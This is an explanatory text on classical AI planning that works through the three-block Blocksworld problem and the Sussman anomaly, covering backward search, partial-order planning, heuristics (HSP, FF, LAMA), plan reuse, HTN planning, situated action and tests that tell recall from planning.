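STRIPS works from goals to actions but keeps updating the current state. A planner can also work entirely backward. It chooses the last action of the plan first, calculates which properties must hold just before that action, and makes them the new goal. It repeats this until every property in the latest goal holds in the initial state.

An action a is *relevant* to a goal G if it meets two conditions:

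- it adds part of the goal: add(a) ∩ G ≠ ∅
- it deletes none of the goal: del(a) ∩ G = ∅

The new goal is then

G′ = (G − add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

The subtraction removes the properties that the action makes true, since these need not hold beforehand. The union adds the action's preconditions. The other properties in G must already be true, and the second condition ensures that the action leaves them true.

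For the three-block problem, G = {on(A, B), on(B, C)}. Two of the 18 actions are relevant, stack(A, B) and stack(B, C). Take stack(A, B) as the last action. It adds on(A, B), clear(A) and hand-empty, it deletes holding(A) and clear(B), and its preconditions are holding(A) and clear(B). The new goal is

G₁ = {on(B, C), holding(A), clear(B)}

Something must now bring about holding(A). The action pick-up(A) adds it and deletes on-table(A), clear(A) and hand-empty. None of these is in G₁, so the action is relevant. Removing holding(A) and putting in the preconditions gives

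G₂ = {on(B, C), clear(B), on-table(A), clear(A), hand-empty}

Repeating the same calculation four more times completes the plan. The hand carries out the steps in the left-hand column from the bottom up.

| Action chosen | What must hold before it |
|---|---|
| stack(A, B) | on(B, C), holding(A), clear(B) |
| pick-up(A) | on(B, C), clear(B), on-table(A), clear(A), hand-empty |
| stack(B, C) | on-table(A), clear(A), holding(B), clear(C) |
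| pick-up(B) | on-table(A), on-table(B), clear(A), clear(B), clear(C), hand-empty |
| put-down(C) | on-table(A), on-table(B), clear(A), clear(B), holding(C) |
| unstack(C, A) | on(C, A), on-table(A), on-table(B), clear(B), clear(C), hand-empty |

The last row is exactly the initial state.

The table shows only the good choices. If the planner had chosen stack(B, C) as the last action, the new goal would have been {on(A, B), holding(B), clear(C)}, which requires the hand to hold B while A sits on top of it. The definition of relevance allows this because stack(B, C) deletes neither goal property, and the definition doesn't require that such a state can exist. For G₁, seven of the 18 actions are relevant. Five of them lead to impossible goals, such as holding two blocks at once. A sixth, unstack(A, B), requires the finished tower to be there already, so only pick-up(A) is useful. Backward search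 avoids actions unrelated to the goal, but it still needs a way to choose among the rest and extra knowledge to recognise impossible goals early.

### The Sussman anomaly

Backward search solves the three-block problem because it keeps track of the whole goal. Many early planners instead tried to achieve one property of the goal before moving on to the next, and they have trouble with this problem. It is known as the *Sussman anomaly*, after Gerald Sussman, who discussed it at MIT in the early 1970s while working on a program that wrote and debugged its own block-stacking plans.

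If the planner begins with on(A, B), it finds, as before, four actions that achieve it: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up A, and stack A on B. To get on(B, C), it then has to take A off B, which undoes on(A, B), and put A down before it can pick up B and stack it on C. Restoring on(A, B) takes two more actions, which gives the ten-action plan on the Cardiff teaching page.

If the planner works on one property at a time and starts with on(B, C), its plan is more than twice as long as necessary, although this order seems more sensible because towers go up from the bottom. Achieving on(B, C) takes only two actions, because B and C are both clear, but it leaves B on C and C on A. To put A on B, the planner has to take B off C and C off A, which undoes on(B, C). It needs six actions to get A onto B, then four to put B back on C, and two more to put A back on B, for a total of fourteen.

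In this problem, a planner that refuses to undo a goal property it has achieved gets stuck whichever property it achieves first. Ranking the differences does not help either, because the two properties can be ordered in only two ways and both fail. The planner has to achieve one property partway through its work on the other. In the six-action plan, the hand first clears A, which on(A, B) requires, then achieves on(B, C), and finally puts A on B.

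Means-ends analysis goes wrong here because it treats each difference as a separate problem. The action model contains the information needed to avoid the mistake. The delete list of stack(A, B) includes clear(B), and pick-up(B) requires clear(B), so stacking A on B too early will prevent B from being lifted. A planner that chooses actions only by their add lists will not detect this conflict until it has committed to an order.

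### Leaving the order open

In one approach, *partial-order planning*, the planner selects the actions it needs and records only the ordering constraints it has found necessary. Earl Sacerdoti's program NOAH worked in roughly this way in 1975, and later planners kept more exact records.

An unfinished plan of this kind consists of a set of actions, some constraints on their order, and a set of *causal links*. A causal link records that one action supplies a property that another needs. For instance, pick-up(A) supplies holding(A) to stack(A, B). The planner also uses two dummy actions. Start comes before everything and adds the properties of the initial state. Finish comes after everything and has the goal properties as its preconditions. The planner then repeats these steps:

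1. Choose a precondition that has no causal link yet.
2. Find an action that adds it, either one already in the plan or a new one. Record the link, and put the supplier before the user.
3. Look for *threats*, which are actions that delete a linked property and could fall between its supplier and its user. Order each threat before the supplier or after the user. If neither is possible, go back and make a different choice.

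The plan is finished when every precondition has a link and no threats remain. Any order of its actions that satisfies the constraints is then a valid plan.

On the three-block problem, Finish requires on(A, B) and on(B, C), so the planner adds stack(A, B) and stack(B, C) without deciding which comes first. To supply holding(A) and holding(B), it adds pick-up(A) and pick-up(B). To supply clear(A), it adds unstack(C, A). The plan now has five actions. Each stack action has to follow the pick-up of the same block, and pick-up(A) has to follow unstack(C, A), but the order is otherwise undecided.

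The first important constraint comes from pick-up(B), which needs clear(B). Start supplies clear(B), and stack(A, B) deletes it. Since stack(A, B) cannot go before Start, it has to go after pick-up(B). This constraint alone rules out the ten-action detour, in which the hand stacked A on B before lifting B.

The action stack(A, B) also needs clear(B). Start can't supply it this time, because pick-up(B) comes in between and a block in the hand does not count as clear. But stack(B, C) makes B clear again, so the planner links it to stack(A, B). B therefore has to be on C before A goes on B.

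The planner finds the other mistake, stacking B on C while C is still on A, when it checks the precondition clear(C) of stack(B, C). C is clear at the start, but unstack(C, A) deletes that property when the hand lifts C. Putting stack(B, C) before unstack(C, A) would not help, because stacking B on C also deletes clear(C), which unstack(C, A) needs. The planner therefore adds a sixth action, put-down(C), which makes C clear again, and places it after unstack(C, A) and before stack(B, C).

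That leaves hand-empty, which all three lifting actions need and delete. Start supplies it to unstack(C, A), put-down(C) supplies it to pick-up(B), and stack(B, C) supplies it to pick-up(A). Among these six actions, every other arrangement leads to a conflict. The constraints now permit only one order, which the planner reached without having to undo anything. It is the same six-action plan that backward search found.

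With one hand and three blocks, the finished plan is a complete sequence, and leaving the order open was useful only while the planner was constructing it. If a second hand were building another tower at the far end of the table, the plan could leave that hand's actions unordered relative to these six.

This flexibility makes the planner's job harder in other respects. The planner can read off which properties hold at each point in a half-built sequence of actions, but usually not in a half-built partial-order plan, where the state after pick-up(B) depends on which other actions come before it. It has to check every causal link against every action that might interfere. It also has to choose a supplier for each precondition and decide which way to order each threat. Because a bad choice may not become apparent until much later, the planner still has to search, even though protecting conditions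 keeps it from undoing its own work.

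## Searching among the actions that could help

Even with a perfect action model and a clear goal, a planner has to pick a good sequence of actions out of an enormous number of possible ones. Helmert (2025), in *State-Space Search*, a set of course slides, counts the ways of arranging blocks in stacks on a table:

| Blocks | Arrangements |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 501 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 |
| 15 | 65,573,803,186,921 |
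| 18 | 588,633,468,315,403,843 |

These figures leave out states in which the hand is holding a block. Including them gives 22 states for three blocks and about 105 million for ten. A computer that examined a million states per second would need about a minute to check every arrangement of ten blocks with the hand empty, and more than 18,000 years for eighteen blocks. The action model stays the same length because the same four lifted actions cover any number of blocks.

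### How hard planning is in general

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any valid plan is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes.

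Planning needs little memory because a program can search for a plan by repeatedly splitting the problem in half. The three-block world has 16 properties and so 65,536 conceivable states, so a plan that never returns to the same state has fewer than 65,536 actions. For each state that might come halfway, the program checks whether a plan of half the length leads there from the start and whether another leads from there to the goal. It does both checks by halving again. After 16 halvings, only single actions are left to check, so the program never has to store more than about 16 halfway states at once. The search can take astronomically long, though, because the program may have to try every state at every level.

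Planning is also as hard as any other problem in PSPACE, because STRIPS actions can imitate any computation that uses limited memory. The properties record what is in the memory, and each action carries out one step of the computation. A fast planner for all STRIPS problems could therefore be used to solve every other problem in PSPACE quickly. Computer scientists generally assume that this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

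Planning can therefore be hard even when the planner knows exactly what every action does. Bylander assumed complete knowledge of the initial state and the actions, and his result holds even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects. Because the result is about the planning problem itself, it applies equally to planners that work backward from the goal and to those that adapt old plans.

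The result describes what a planner may face if it has to accept any STRIPS problem, but some domains are easier. In Blocksworld, a program can always put all the blocks on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most four actions per block. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) considered the domains that researchers used as tests around 2000. In almost all of them, a program can in principle find some valid plan in time that grows only moderately with problem size.

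### Any plan or the shortest plan

Taking all the stacks apart first can waste many actions. Suppose A is already on B and B on C, and the goal is to keep this tower and put a fourth block, D, on top. Two actions are enough, but this method uses ten. Finding a shortest plan is much harder than finding any plan. For Blocksworld it is *NP-complete*, meaning it belongs to a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case.

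In *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2025) distinguish *cost-optimal* planning, which requires a lowest-cost plan, from *satisficing* planning, in which any valid plan is acceptable but lower-cost plans are better. If every action has the same cost, the lowest-cost plan is the shortest. They warn against drawing general conclusions from satisficing planning in Blocksworld, because a fixed policy can solve every problem there without search.

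Planners also differ in what they guarantee. A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid, and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. The original STRIPS algorithm was sound but incomplete. Checking whether a plan is valid is quick, so a program that isn't sound can still be useful if something else checks its plans. Checking that a plan has the lowest cost is harder, because it requires proving that no lower-cost plan exists, which is PSPACE-complete in general.

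### Searching forward with an estimate

A *forward search* starts from the initial state, applies every action possible there, and continues from the resulting states. It is sound because it calculates each state with the real update rule. Without guidance, it may have to examine most of the states that are closer to the start than the goal is. A *heuristic* estimates how many more actions it would take to reach the goal from each state, so the planner can explore the most promising states first.

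*Greedy best-first search* keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet explored, and explores the one with the lowest estimate next. A*, an older algorithm, adds the number of actions taken so far to the estimate and explores the state with the lowest total. If the heuristic is *admissible*, meaning that it never overestimates, A* returns a shortest plan. According to Katz and colleagues, A* is very inefficient when any valid plan would do, because it spends most of its effort ruling out shorter ones.

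A programmer can work out a good heuristic by hand for a single puzzle, but a general planner has to derive one from the action model.

### Ignoring what actions make false

The most widely used way to derive a heuristic is *delete relaxation*. The planner imagines a simpler world in which actions add properties but never remove any. The update rule becomes

s′ = s ∪ add(a)

and the length of a plan in this relaxed world serves as an estimate for the real one.

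On the three-block problem, the shortest relaxed plan has five actions:

1. Unstack C from A. A is now clear and the hand holds C. The hand also still counts as empty, and C still counts as clear and as being on A.
2. Pick up B, which is possible because the hand "is empty".
3. Stack B on C, which is possible because C "is clear".
4. Pick up A.
5. Stack A on B.

The real plan has six actions, and the relaxed plan omits only one of them, putting C down. That action empties the hand so that it can pick up B, and clears C so that B can go on top of it. Both conditions hold at the start and become false only when the hand lifts C. In the relaxed world they never become false, so no action has to restore them.

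The shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real plan, because every real plan also works in the relaxed world. Its length is therefore an admissible heuristic. It is exact for some problems, such as finding the shortest route on a map. Torralba and Croitoru (2018) point out in *Delete Relaxation Heuristics* that such a route never returns to a place it has left, so it doesn't matter that the relaxed traveller remains in every place already visited. The estimate is poor for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, where five discs take 31 moves but the relaxed estimate is five. For large Blocksworld problems, the estimate is a quarter of the true distance in the worst case, according to the lecture slides *Delete Relaxation* (2019).

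An underestimate can put states in the wrong order, but it does no harm if it is equally low for every state. At the start of the three-block problem, the hand can either unstack C or pick up B.

| First action | Shortest relaxed plan from there | Shortest real plan from there |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | 5 | 5 |
| Pick up B | 4 | 7 |

The heuristic ranks picking up B first, which is a mistake because the hand must put B down again before it can move C. In the relaxed problem, the hand could stack B on C and then take C off A, since C would still count as clear. This conflict causes the Sussman anomaly, and the relaxation hides it by ignoring the delete lists.

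A greedy best-first search soon recovers. It explores the state in which the hand holds B, then the one in which B is on C, where the estimate is four again. From there the hand can only take B off, which leads back to a state the search has already reached. The search then turns to the other state on its list, in which the hand has unstacked C. The finished plan doesn't include the wasted moves.

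### Approximating the relaxed plan

Finding some relaxed plan is easy. A program can keep applying actions until the goal holds, and it never needs to apply the same action twice, because what an action adds stays true. But this plan may include many actions that are irrelevant to the goal. In an example from Torralba and Croitoru, a relaxed plan for driving from Saarbrücken to Moscow could include trips to Hong Kong and Cape Town. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard, and a planner needs an estimate for every state it examines, so in practice planners approximate the shortest plan.

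HSP, a planner by Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner, estimates a cost for each property separately and then combines the costs. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, define the cost of a property as 0 if it already holds. Otherwise the planner looks at every action that adds the property, sums the costs of that action's preconditions, and takes the smallest sum plus 1 for the action itself. For the three-block problem this gives:

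| Property | Cost | How the planner gets it |
|---|---|---|
| clear(A) | 1 | unstack(C, A), whose preconditions all hold |
| holding(B) | 1 | pick-up(B), whose preconditions all hold |
| holding(A) | 2 | pick-up(A), which needs clear(A) |
| on(B, C) | 2 | stack(B, C), which needs holding(B) |
| on(A, B) | 3 | stack(A, B), which needs holding(A) |

The two goal properties take 2 and 3 actions to achieve, and HSP adds these numbers to get 5, the length of the shortest relaxed plan. The sum is right here because the two goals share no actions. But if a robot has to take a hammer and a screwdriver out of a closed toolbox, each tool takes 2 actions, opening the box and taking the tool out, so HSP estimates 4. Three actions are enough, because the robot needs to open the box only once. The additive heuristic can therefore overestimate, so A* is not guaranteed to find a shortest plan with it.

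Bonet and Geffner also considered using the largest cost instead of the sum. This never overestimates, but it is much less informative. For the three-block problem, it gives 3. In an example from Torralba and Croitoru, it gives 4 for a truck that has to deliver one package, and it would still give 4 with 101 packages going to the same place.

HSP entered the first international planning competition, in 1998, when few planners searched forward through states. It used *hill-climbing*, in which the planner repeatedly moves to one of the next states with the lowest estimate. In the first round it solved 82 of 140 problems, while its three rivals each solved 63 or 64, though two of them were faster on average. In the second round it solved 9 of 15, and the best planner solved 11. Hill-climbing is incomplete because the planner can get stuck, so Bonet and Geffner used best-first search instead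 in a later version, HSP2. It ranks each state by the number of actions so far plus five times the estimate. This usually finds a plan faster than equal weights would, but the plan is often longer.

### Graphplan's layers and FF

HSP's rivals in 1998 used other methods, mainly Graphplan, which Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst had published in 1995. Graphplan builds a graph with alternating layers of properties and actions. The first layer contains the properties of the initial state. The second contains every action whose preconditions are in the first, and the third contains everything that might be true after one step, including whatever was true before.

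For the three-block problem, the first action layer contains unstack(C, A) and pick-up(B). The next layer gains holding(C), clear(A) and holding(B). These can't all be true at once, and Graphplan records some of the conflicts. It marks two actions as *mutually exclusive* if one deletes something that the other needs or adds. Unstack(C, A) and pick-up(B) exclude each other because both need an empty hand and delete hand-empty. Graphplan then marks clear(A) and holding(B) as mutually exclusive too, because the hand can bring about only one of them in one step.

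Graphplan adds layers until one contains all the goal properties with no two marked as exclusive. It then searches backward through the layers for a plan, and adds another layer if it finds none. Several actions can share a step if they don't interfere, and Graphplan finds a plan with as few steps as possible. In Blocksworld, every action uses the same hand, so each step contains a single action, and the three-block problem takes six steps.

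Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel used Graphplan to improve on HSP's estimate. Their planner, FF (Fast-Forward), runs Graphplan on the relaxed problem from each state it evaluates. The relaxed problem has no deletions and therefore no exclusions, so the backward pass never has to revise a choice. Hoffmann and Nebel proved that the whole computation takes polynomial time. On the three-block problem, on(A, B) first appears after three steps and on(B, C) after two. Working backward, FF selects stack(A, B), then pick-up(A) and stack(B, C), and finally unstack(C, A) and pick-up(B), so its estimate is five actions.

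For the toolbox, FF gets the correct answer of three, because its relaxed plan includes opening the box only once. FF doesn't always find the shortest relaxed plan, so its estimate isn't admissible either, but on Hoffmann and Nebel's test problems it was usually lower than HSP's. FF also uses the relaxed plan to pick out the actions that look useful in the current state, and at first it considers only those.

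FF uses a search method called *enforced hill-climbing*. From the current state, it examines all states one action away, then two, and so on, until it finds one with a lower estimated distance to the goal. It adds the actions that lead there to its plan and repeats the search from the new state. This works well when a better state is usually only a few actions away, but FF never undoes these actions during this search. It can therefore reach a *dead end*, a state from which no plan leads to the goal, such as when a truck it needs has run out of fuel in a place with none. If enforced hill-climbing fails, FF starts over with a greedy best-first search, which finds a plan if one exists, given enough time and memory. At the 2000 planning competition, FF outperformed all the other fully automatic planners.

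### Landmarks and LAMA

HSP and FF both estimate how far away the goal is. A planner can also look for *landmarks*, which *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011) defines as properties that are true at some point during every valid plan. In *The LAMA Planner*, Richter and Westphal (2014) give the example of a box that must be flown from one city to another. If the first city has one airport, the box has to be at that airport at some point. If there is only one plane, the box has to be in it at some point. If there are two planes, the landmark is that the box is in one or the other.

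Deciding whether a property is a landmark is as hard as planning, so planners look only for landmarks they can find quickly. One method works backward from the goal. In the three-block problem, holding(A) must be true before on(A, B) can be achieved, and clear(A) must be true before that, so both are landmarks. Working backward from on(B, C) in the same way shows that holding(B) is also a landmark.

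A planner can also put landmarks in order. Achieving landmark L before landmark M is a *reasonable* order if achieving M first would mean undoing it to achieve L and then achieving it again. Both detours of the Sussman anomaly undo a landmark this way, and the order clear(A), on(B, C), on(A, B) avoids them. These orderings come from the delete lists, so they can supply some of the information that the relaxed plan leaves out.

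LAMA, by Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal, combines landmarks with a version of FF's heuristic. Its landmark heuristic counts the landmarks that the planner hasn't yet reached, plus those that have become false again and are still needed for the goal or the next landmark. When the hand lifts C, for example, LAMA counts clear(C) again, because stacking B on C requires it. LAMA uses both heuristics because the landmark count was not competitive on its own.

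LAMA keeps a separate list of unexplored states for each heuristic instead of merging the two estimates into one number. It takes states from both lists, so if one heuristic is misleading, the search can still advance with the other. Two further lists contain only states reached by actions that at least one heuristic marks as useful. Whenever LAMA finds a state with a better estimate than any before, it gives these two lists priority for the next 1,000 states. It keeps actions not marked as useful available, whereas FF at first excludes them.

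LAMA first searches greedily to find any valid plan quickly. It then uses the remaining time to look for lower-cost plans, with a version of A* that multiplies the estimate by a weight. It lowers the weight from one search to the next, so that the cost of the actions so far counts for more. Each time it finds a better plan, it starts again from the initial state, because continuing the same search would mostly explore states near the end of that plan and leave any high-cost actions at the beginning in place.

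At the 2008 competition, planners had 30 minutes for each of 270 problems. The score for each solved problem was the cost of the best known plan divided by the cost of the planner's own plan, so the maximum was normally 1. In Richter and Westphal's recalculation, LAMA scored 227, and the next best planner, a version of FF that ignored action costs, scored 169. LAMA would still have scored 183 if it had run 100 times slower.

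Richter and Westphal also tested the parts separately. LAMA scored 227 points in full and 182 with its first plans alone, so the repeated searches contributed 45. Without landmarks, the score fell to 201. Taking action costs into account in the two heuristics did not help, since a version that gave all actions the same cost when estimating distances scored 229. Making the original FF-style heuristic sensitive to costs did more harm. The planner found better plans at first but solved far fewer problems.

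## Planning from remembered plans instead of action effects

LAMA builds each plan from the action model alone, even if it solved an almost identical problem a minute earlier. People seldom plan this way. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, describes a father who asks his two-year-old son which way to turn at an intersection. The boy picks the direction they took to the supermarket the day before, and explains: "I have a memory: Buy donut." On this rival account, much of a good planner's knowledge is of whole procedures that have worked before. Researchers have built such knowledge into programs in several ways, but most of these programs still need action effects somewhere.

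### Saving a plan as a single action

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes an addition to STRIPS that saves each finished plan in a general form, called a *macro-operator*. STRIPS can later use this macro-operator like a single action.

In one example, the robot is in room R1 and has to fetch a box from room R2. The plan is to go through door D1 into R2 and push the box back through D1 into R1. This exact plan would rarely be useful again, so the program replaces the names with variables. Using one variable for each name would make the macro too narrow, because nothing in the plan requires the box to end up in the room where the robot started. Replacing every name can also go wrong, for example if the robot's only push action worked from R2 into R1, because the plan would then fail with any other room in place of R2.

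The program therefore starts by replacing each occurrence of a name with a separate variable. It then checks each action's preconditions again, and merges variables or restores a name only where a precondition requires it. The resulting macro takes the robot from one room into a second and pushes a box from there into a third, which may be the room where the robot started.

STRIPS also records what each action in the macro adds, how long the addition lasts and which later actions rely on it. It can use this record to extract part of a macro. It marks the effects it wants, goes through the actions from last to first, and drops any action that contributes neither a wanted effect nor a precondition of an action it has kept. In one example, this cuts a plan from seven actions to three.

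Fikes and colleagues tested the program on a sequence of five problems about moving a robot and boxes between rooms. Macros reduced the total time from 9 minutes 42 seconds to 3 minutes 54 seconds on the second problem, and from 14 minutes 9 seconds to 4 minutes 37 seconds on the fourth. On the third, they saved only 29 seconds. The fifth problem needed eleven actions, and STRIPS could solve it only with macros. The researchers had designed the sequence to illustrate the uses of macros, so the savings are probably larger than they would be on randomly chosen problems.

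Every macro adds an action to consider at each step of a search, so a program that saves too many can become slower as it learns. Fikes and colleagues limited this by deleting macros that were contained in longer ones, which left two after the five problems. The blog post *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, which borrows their paper's title, promotes a 2026 conference paper claiming that two of the earlier paper's techniques can still produce policies that beat the best current planners. These are *lifting*, which replaces names with variables, and *regression*, the calculation that backward search uses.

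Planning with a macro-operator still relies on knowledge of action effects. STRIPS computes the macro's preconditions and effects from those of its component actions, then selects the macro by its add list, as it does any other operator.

### Adapting a recipe

*Case-based planning* relies more heavily on memory. A case-based planner stores old problems with their solutions, looks for the one most like the new problem, and adapts its solution. Hammond (1986), in *CHEF*, described a program of this kind that creates recipes for Szechwan dishes. Its best-known example is a stir-fry of beef and broccoli:

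1. CHEF searches its memory for a recipe that meets as many of the requirements as possible, and finds beef with green beans.
2. It substitutes broccoli for the green beans. A stored rule about broccoli makes it add a step for chopping.
3. It runs the new recipe in a simulated kitchen, and the broccoli comes out soggy.
4. It traces the failure back through the simulator's rules. Stir-frying beef releases liquid into the pan, and broccoli cooked in liquid loses its crispness.
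5. It recognises a general type of failure, in which a side effect of one step spoils a condition that a simultaneous step depends on. CHEF has stored several repairs for this type. It chooses to split the step, so that the beef and the broccoli cook separately and go together at the end.
6. It saves the repaired recipe under the goals it satisfies and the problem it avoids. It also records which features of the request predicted the problem.

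When a user later asks for chicken with snow peas, CHEF uses what it has learned to predict that the peas will get soggy, and it starts from the beef-and-broccoli recipe to avoid this.

CHEF stores recipes, failures and repairs, and produces its first draft without searching through action effects. But it needs an action model, the simulator's rules, to detect that the draft fails and to explain why. Cooking the dish in a real kitchen could replace the simulator for detecting the failure, since a person could taste that the broccoli is soggy. Working out that the beef made it soggy would still require knowledge of what frying beef does.

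### Breaking a task into parts

A *hierarchical task network* (HTN) planner, a type that grew out of Sacerdoti's NOAH, stores *methods* for breaking a task into smaller tasks. The user gives it a task to perform, and it keeps applying methods until only ordinary actions remain. For Blocksworld, an engineer might write these:

- To build a tower, clear every block that belongs in it, then stack the blocks in order from the bottom up.
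- To clear a block that has another on top, clear the upper block, unstack it and put it down.
- To clear a block that has nothing on top, do nothing.

Given the three-block problem and the task of building a tower with A on B and B on C, the planner first clears A by unstacking C and putting it down. B and C are then already clear, so it puts B on C and A on B, which completes the usual six-action plan. It never tries stacking A on B too early, because whoever wrote the first method had already solved the Sussman anomaly and stored the solution as an order of tasks.

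The planner still has to check whether a block is clear when it chooses a method. SHOP, an HTN planner that Dana Nau and colleagues introduced in 1999, plans actions in the order the agent will carry them out and uses add and delete lists to update the state after each one. Its methods reduce the search, but it still needs the action effects to determine which methods apply.

An HTN planner can find only the plans that its methods allow. If the tower is already standing, the methods above take it apart and rebuild it in eight actions, whereas a planner that searches from effects would return an empty plan. Planning with methods can also be hard in general. Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Nau proved in 1994 that no program can decide, for every HTN problem, whether a solution exists. A STRIPS plan never needs to return to an earlier state, but an HTN plan may have to, because a method can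 require more tasks even after the world has returned to that state. If methods call themselves, there may be no limit on how long a plan has to be.

### Whether reuse saves work

Nebel and Koehler (*Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, 1995) proved that in the worst case, adapting an old plan is no easier than finding a new one, even if the old and new problems have the same initial state and their goals differ by a single property. Suppose a program could always adapt a plan quickly to one additional goal property. It could start with an empty plan, which solves any problem that has no goal, and add the properties of the real goal one at a time. Planning from scratch would then take only one quick adaptation per property, so it would be quick too. This is almost certainly impossible, because planning is PSPACE-complete.

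The Sussman anomaly shows on a small scale how one more goal condition can disrupt a plan. The four-action plan for putting A on B needs only two more actions to put B on C as well, but they have to go in the middle. A program that could add actions only at the beginning or end would have to add six.

Keeping as much of an old plan as possible, which some designers of reuse systems hoped would save effort, can be harder than planning from scratch. Nebel and Koehler found a class of problems where planning from scratch is quick but finding a plan that retains the most old steps is NP-complete. They concluded that trying to retain as many steps as possible makes sense mainly when changing a plan is itself undesirable.

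A reuse program also has to choose an old plan and match its objects to those in the new problem. This matching is NP-hard too, even in Blocksworld if the goal has several stacks. In Nebel and Koehler's experiments with eight blocks, a program called SPA sometimes took over five times as long to adapt a plan as to find one from scratch, though they ran it without the special Blocksworld rules that would have made it much faster. Another program, MRL, saved time on e-mail tasks but none in Blocksworld, where every object is a block, so there are many possible matches.

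These proofs include cases where the old plan is no help at all. *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse* (de Haan, Roubickova and Szeider, 2013) examines when a useful old plan makes planning easier, for programs that keep the old plan whole and add actions before or after it. Limiting the number of added actions is probably not enough to make this fast in general. With 1,000 actions to choose from, there are 10¹⁵ sequences of five. Planning is fast if the added actions come from a small set, however often the plan repeats them. The state after such a sequence depends only on which of these actions took effect and the order in which they last did so, which gives at most 16 possibilities for a set of three actions.

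Reusing plans therefore helps in domains where similar problems have similar solutions, provided the program can find the right plan with little computation.

### Acting without following a plan

All these programs are based on the assumption that a plan, whether new or remembered, determines what the agent does. In the 1980s, researchers who studied *situated action* argued that skilled activity is mostly a response to the situation at hand.

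*Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) begins by comparing two kinds of navigator. A European navigator charts a course before leaving and relates every move to it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off with only a destination and responds to wind, waves and stars as they change. He can point towards the destination at any moment but can't describe his course. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, thought that all purposeful action resembles the Trukese navigator's, even when people have a plan.

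Someone about to canoe down rapids may plan to keep left and pass between two rocks, but once in the water, they depend on their skill in responding to the current. Suchman argued that the plan's purpose is to put them in the best position to use that skill. She objected to AI researchers treating plans as models of action because a model, strictly speaking, has the same structure as what it represents. A plan for the rapids contains nothing that corresponds to most of what the canoeist does.

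In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) contrasted two views of how people use plans. The *plan-as-program* view is that an agent executes a plan the way a computer executes a procedure. The *plan-as-communication* view, which they favoured, is that using a plan is like following instructions in ordinary language. "Turn left at the church" is useful only to someone who can recognise the church, cross the road and cope with a blocked pavement, all of which the instruction leaves out.

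Philip Agre and David Chapman had already built Pengi, a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi picked out things by their current role, such as "the bee that is chasing me", and connected them directly to actions without making plans. In terms of the two-part account, it had something like a policy and did not search through remembered effects.

Simon, who had described problem solving as matching blueprints and recipes, argued with Alonso Vera in *Situated Action* (1993) that systems like Pengi are symbolic after all. They defined symbols as patterns that *designate* things, meaning that a system can use them to access an object, a sensory stimulus or a motor action. Pengi's "bee that is chasing me" is a symbol by this definition. They also denied that symbolic systems must plan everything in advance. Such a system can respond directly to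 a stimulus, or constantly alternate between perceiving, thinking and acting, with or without a long-term plan.

William Clancey replied in the same volume of *Cognitive Science* that Vera and Simon had confused representations that people look at and interpret, such as written recipes and maps, with what happens in the brain when someone acts. He argued that the brain's activity is not a text that someone inside the head reads. He thought that perceiving and acting develop together as the brain coordinates them, with no stored description in between. A symbolic model may accurately describe the resulting pattern of behaviour without describing the mechanism.

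Vera and Simon define "symbolic" so broadly that even a table of fixed responses would count, and it is hard to think of a working agent that wouldn't. So even if they were right about symbols, it wouldn't follow that skilled agents store action effects and search through them. They also accepted that people frequently act without planning, which concedes much of what matters here. The situated-action account is most convincing where the agent gets constant feedback and can correct its mistakes, as in steering a boat. It is less convincing where an early mistake is irreversible, such as driving the only truck to a place with no fuel. An agent that hasn't made that mistake before can avoid it only by predicting the result of the drive.

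### Telling recall from planning

Changing one part of a problem can often reveal how a system plans. In the table, the system must write out the whole plan before acting, so it gets no feedback from the world.

| Change | A remembered plan | A policy | A search through action effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different goal | fails, unless the old plan happens to fit | works only if it covers the new goal | works |
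| Different effect of an action | fails if the plan relied on the old effect | fails if its rules relied on the old effect | works, once the action model is up to date |
| More objects | usually fails | works if its rules are general | works, but may take too long |
| Different names | works only if the system can match the names | works only if the system can match the names | works as before |

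The experimenter has to choose the new goal carefully. If all three blocks start on the table, a system that remembers a plan for A on B on C can get C on A on B by swapping the letters. Nebel and Koehler note that this works whenever two problems are identical except for the names of the objects. If C starts on A in both problems, renaming the blocks can't turn the original problem into one with the goal C on B on A. A system that solves both has done more than swap names, though it may still have seen both solutions or know a general method for building towers.

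Changing an action's effect is the most direct test of whether the system uses action effects. Suppose that a block tips over when the hand puts it on the table, so that nothing can go on top of it. A fourth block, D, is already on the table. The usual plan now fails at its fourth action, because B can't go on C. A planner would stack C on D instead of putting it on the table and leave the rest of the plan unchanged. The test works only if the change makes the usual plan fail. If blocks instead stuck together permanently when stacked, the usual six actions would still work, so success wouldn't show whether the system had used the changed effect or remembered the plan.

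If the system fails this test, the experimenter can check whether its plan would have worked under the ordinary rules. If so, the system may have remembered the plan, or it may have searched correctly but used the ordinary action effects. If the plan fails under both sets of rules, that suggests the system made a mistake in tracking the state or in the search.

Enlarging the problem from three blocks to twenty makes it unlikely that the system remembers the exact answer. It could still remember a procedure, such as putting every block on the table and rebuilding, which works for any number of blocks. Asking for a shortest plan makes this shortcut less useful. Failure on the larger problem is also hard to interpret, because the system may be using the same method on both. If it predicts the result of each action correctly 99% of the time, it will get through six actions without a mistake 94%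 of the time, but through eighty only 45% of the time.

A common test for language models is an *obfuscated task*, made by renaming everything in a planning problem. The structure stays the same, so a classical planner needs the same search as before. If another system does as well as it did on the original problem, it didn't depend on the familiar names, although it could still have matched the new problem to an old one by its structure.

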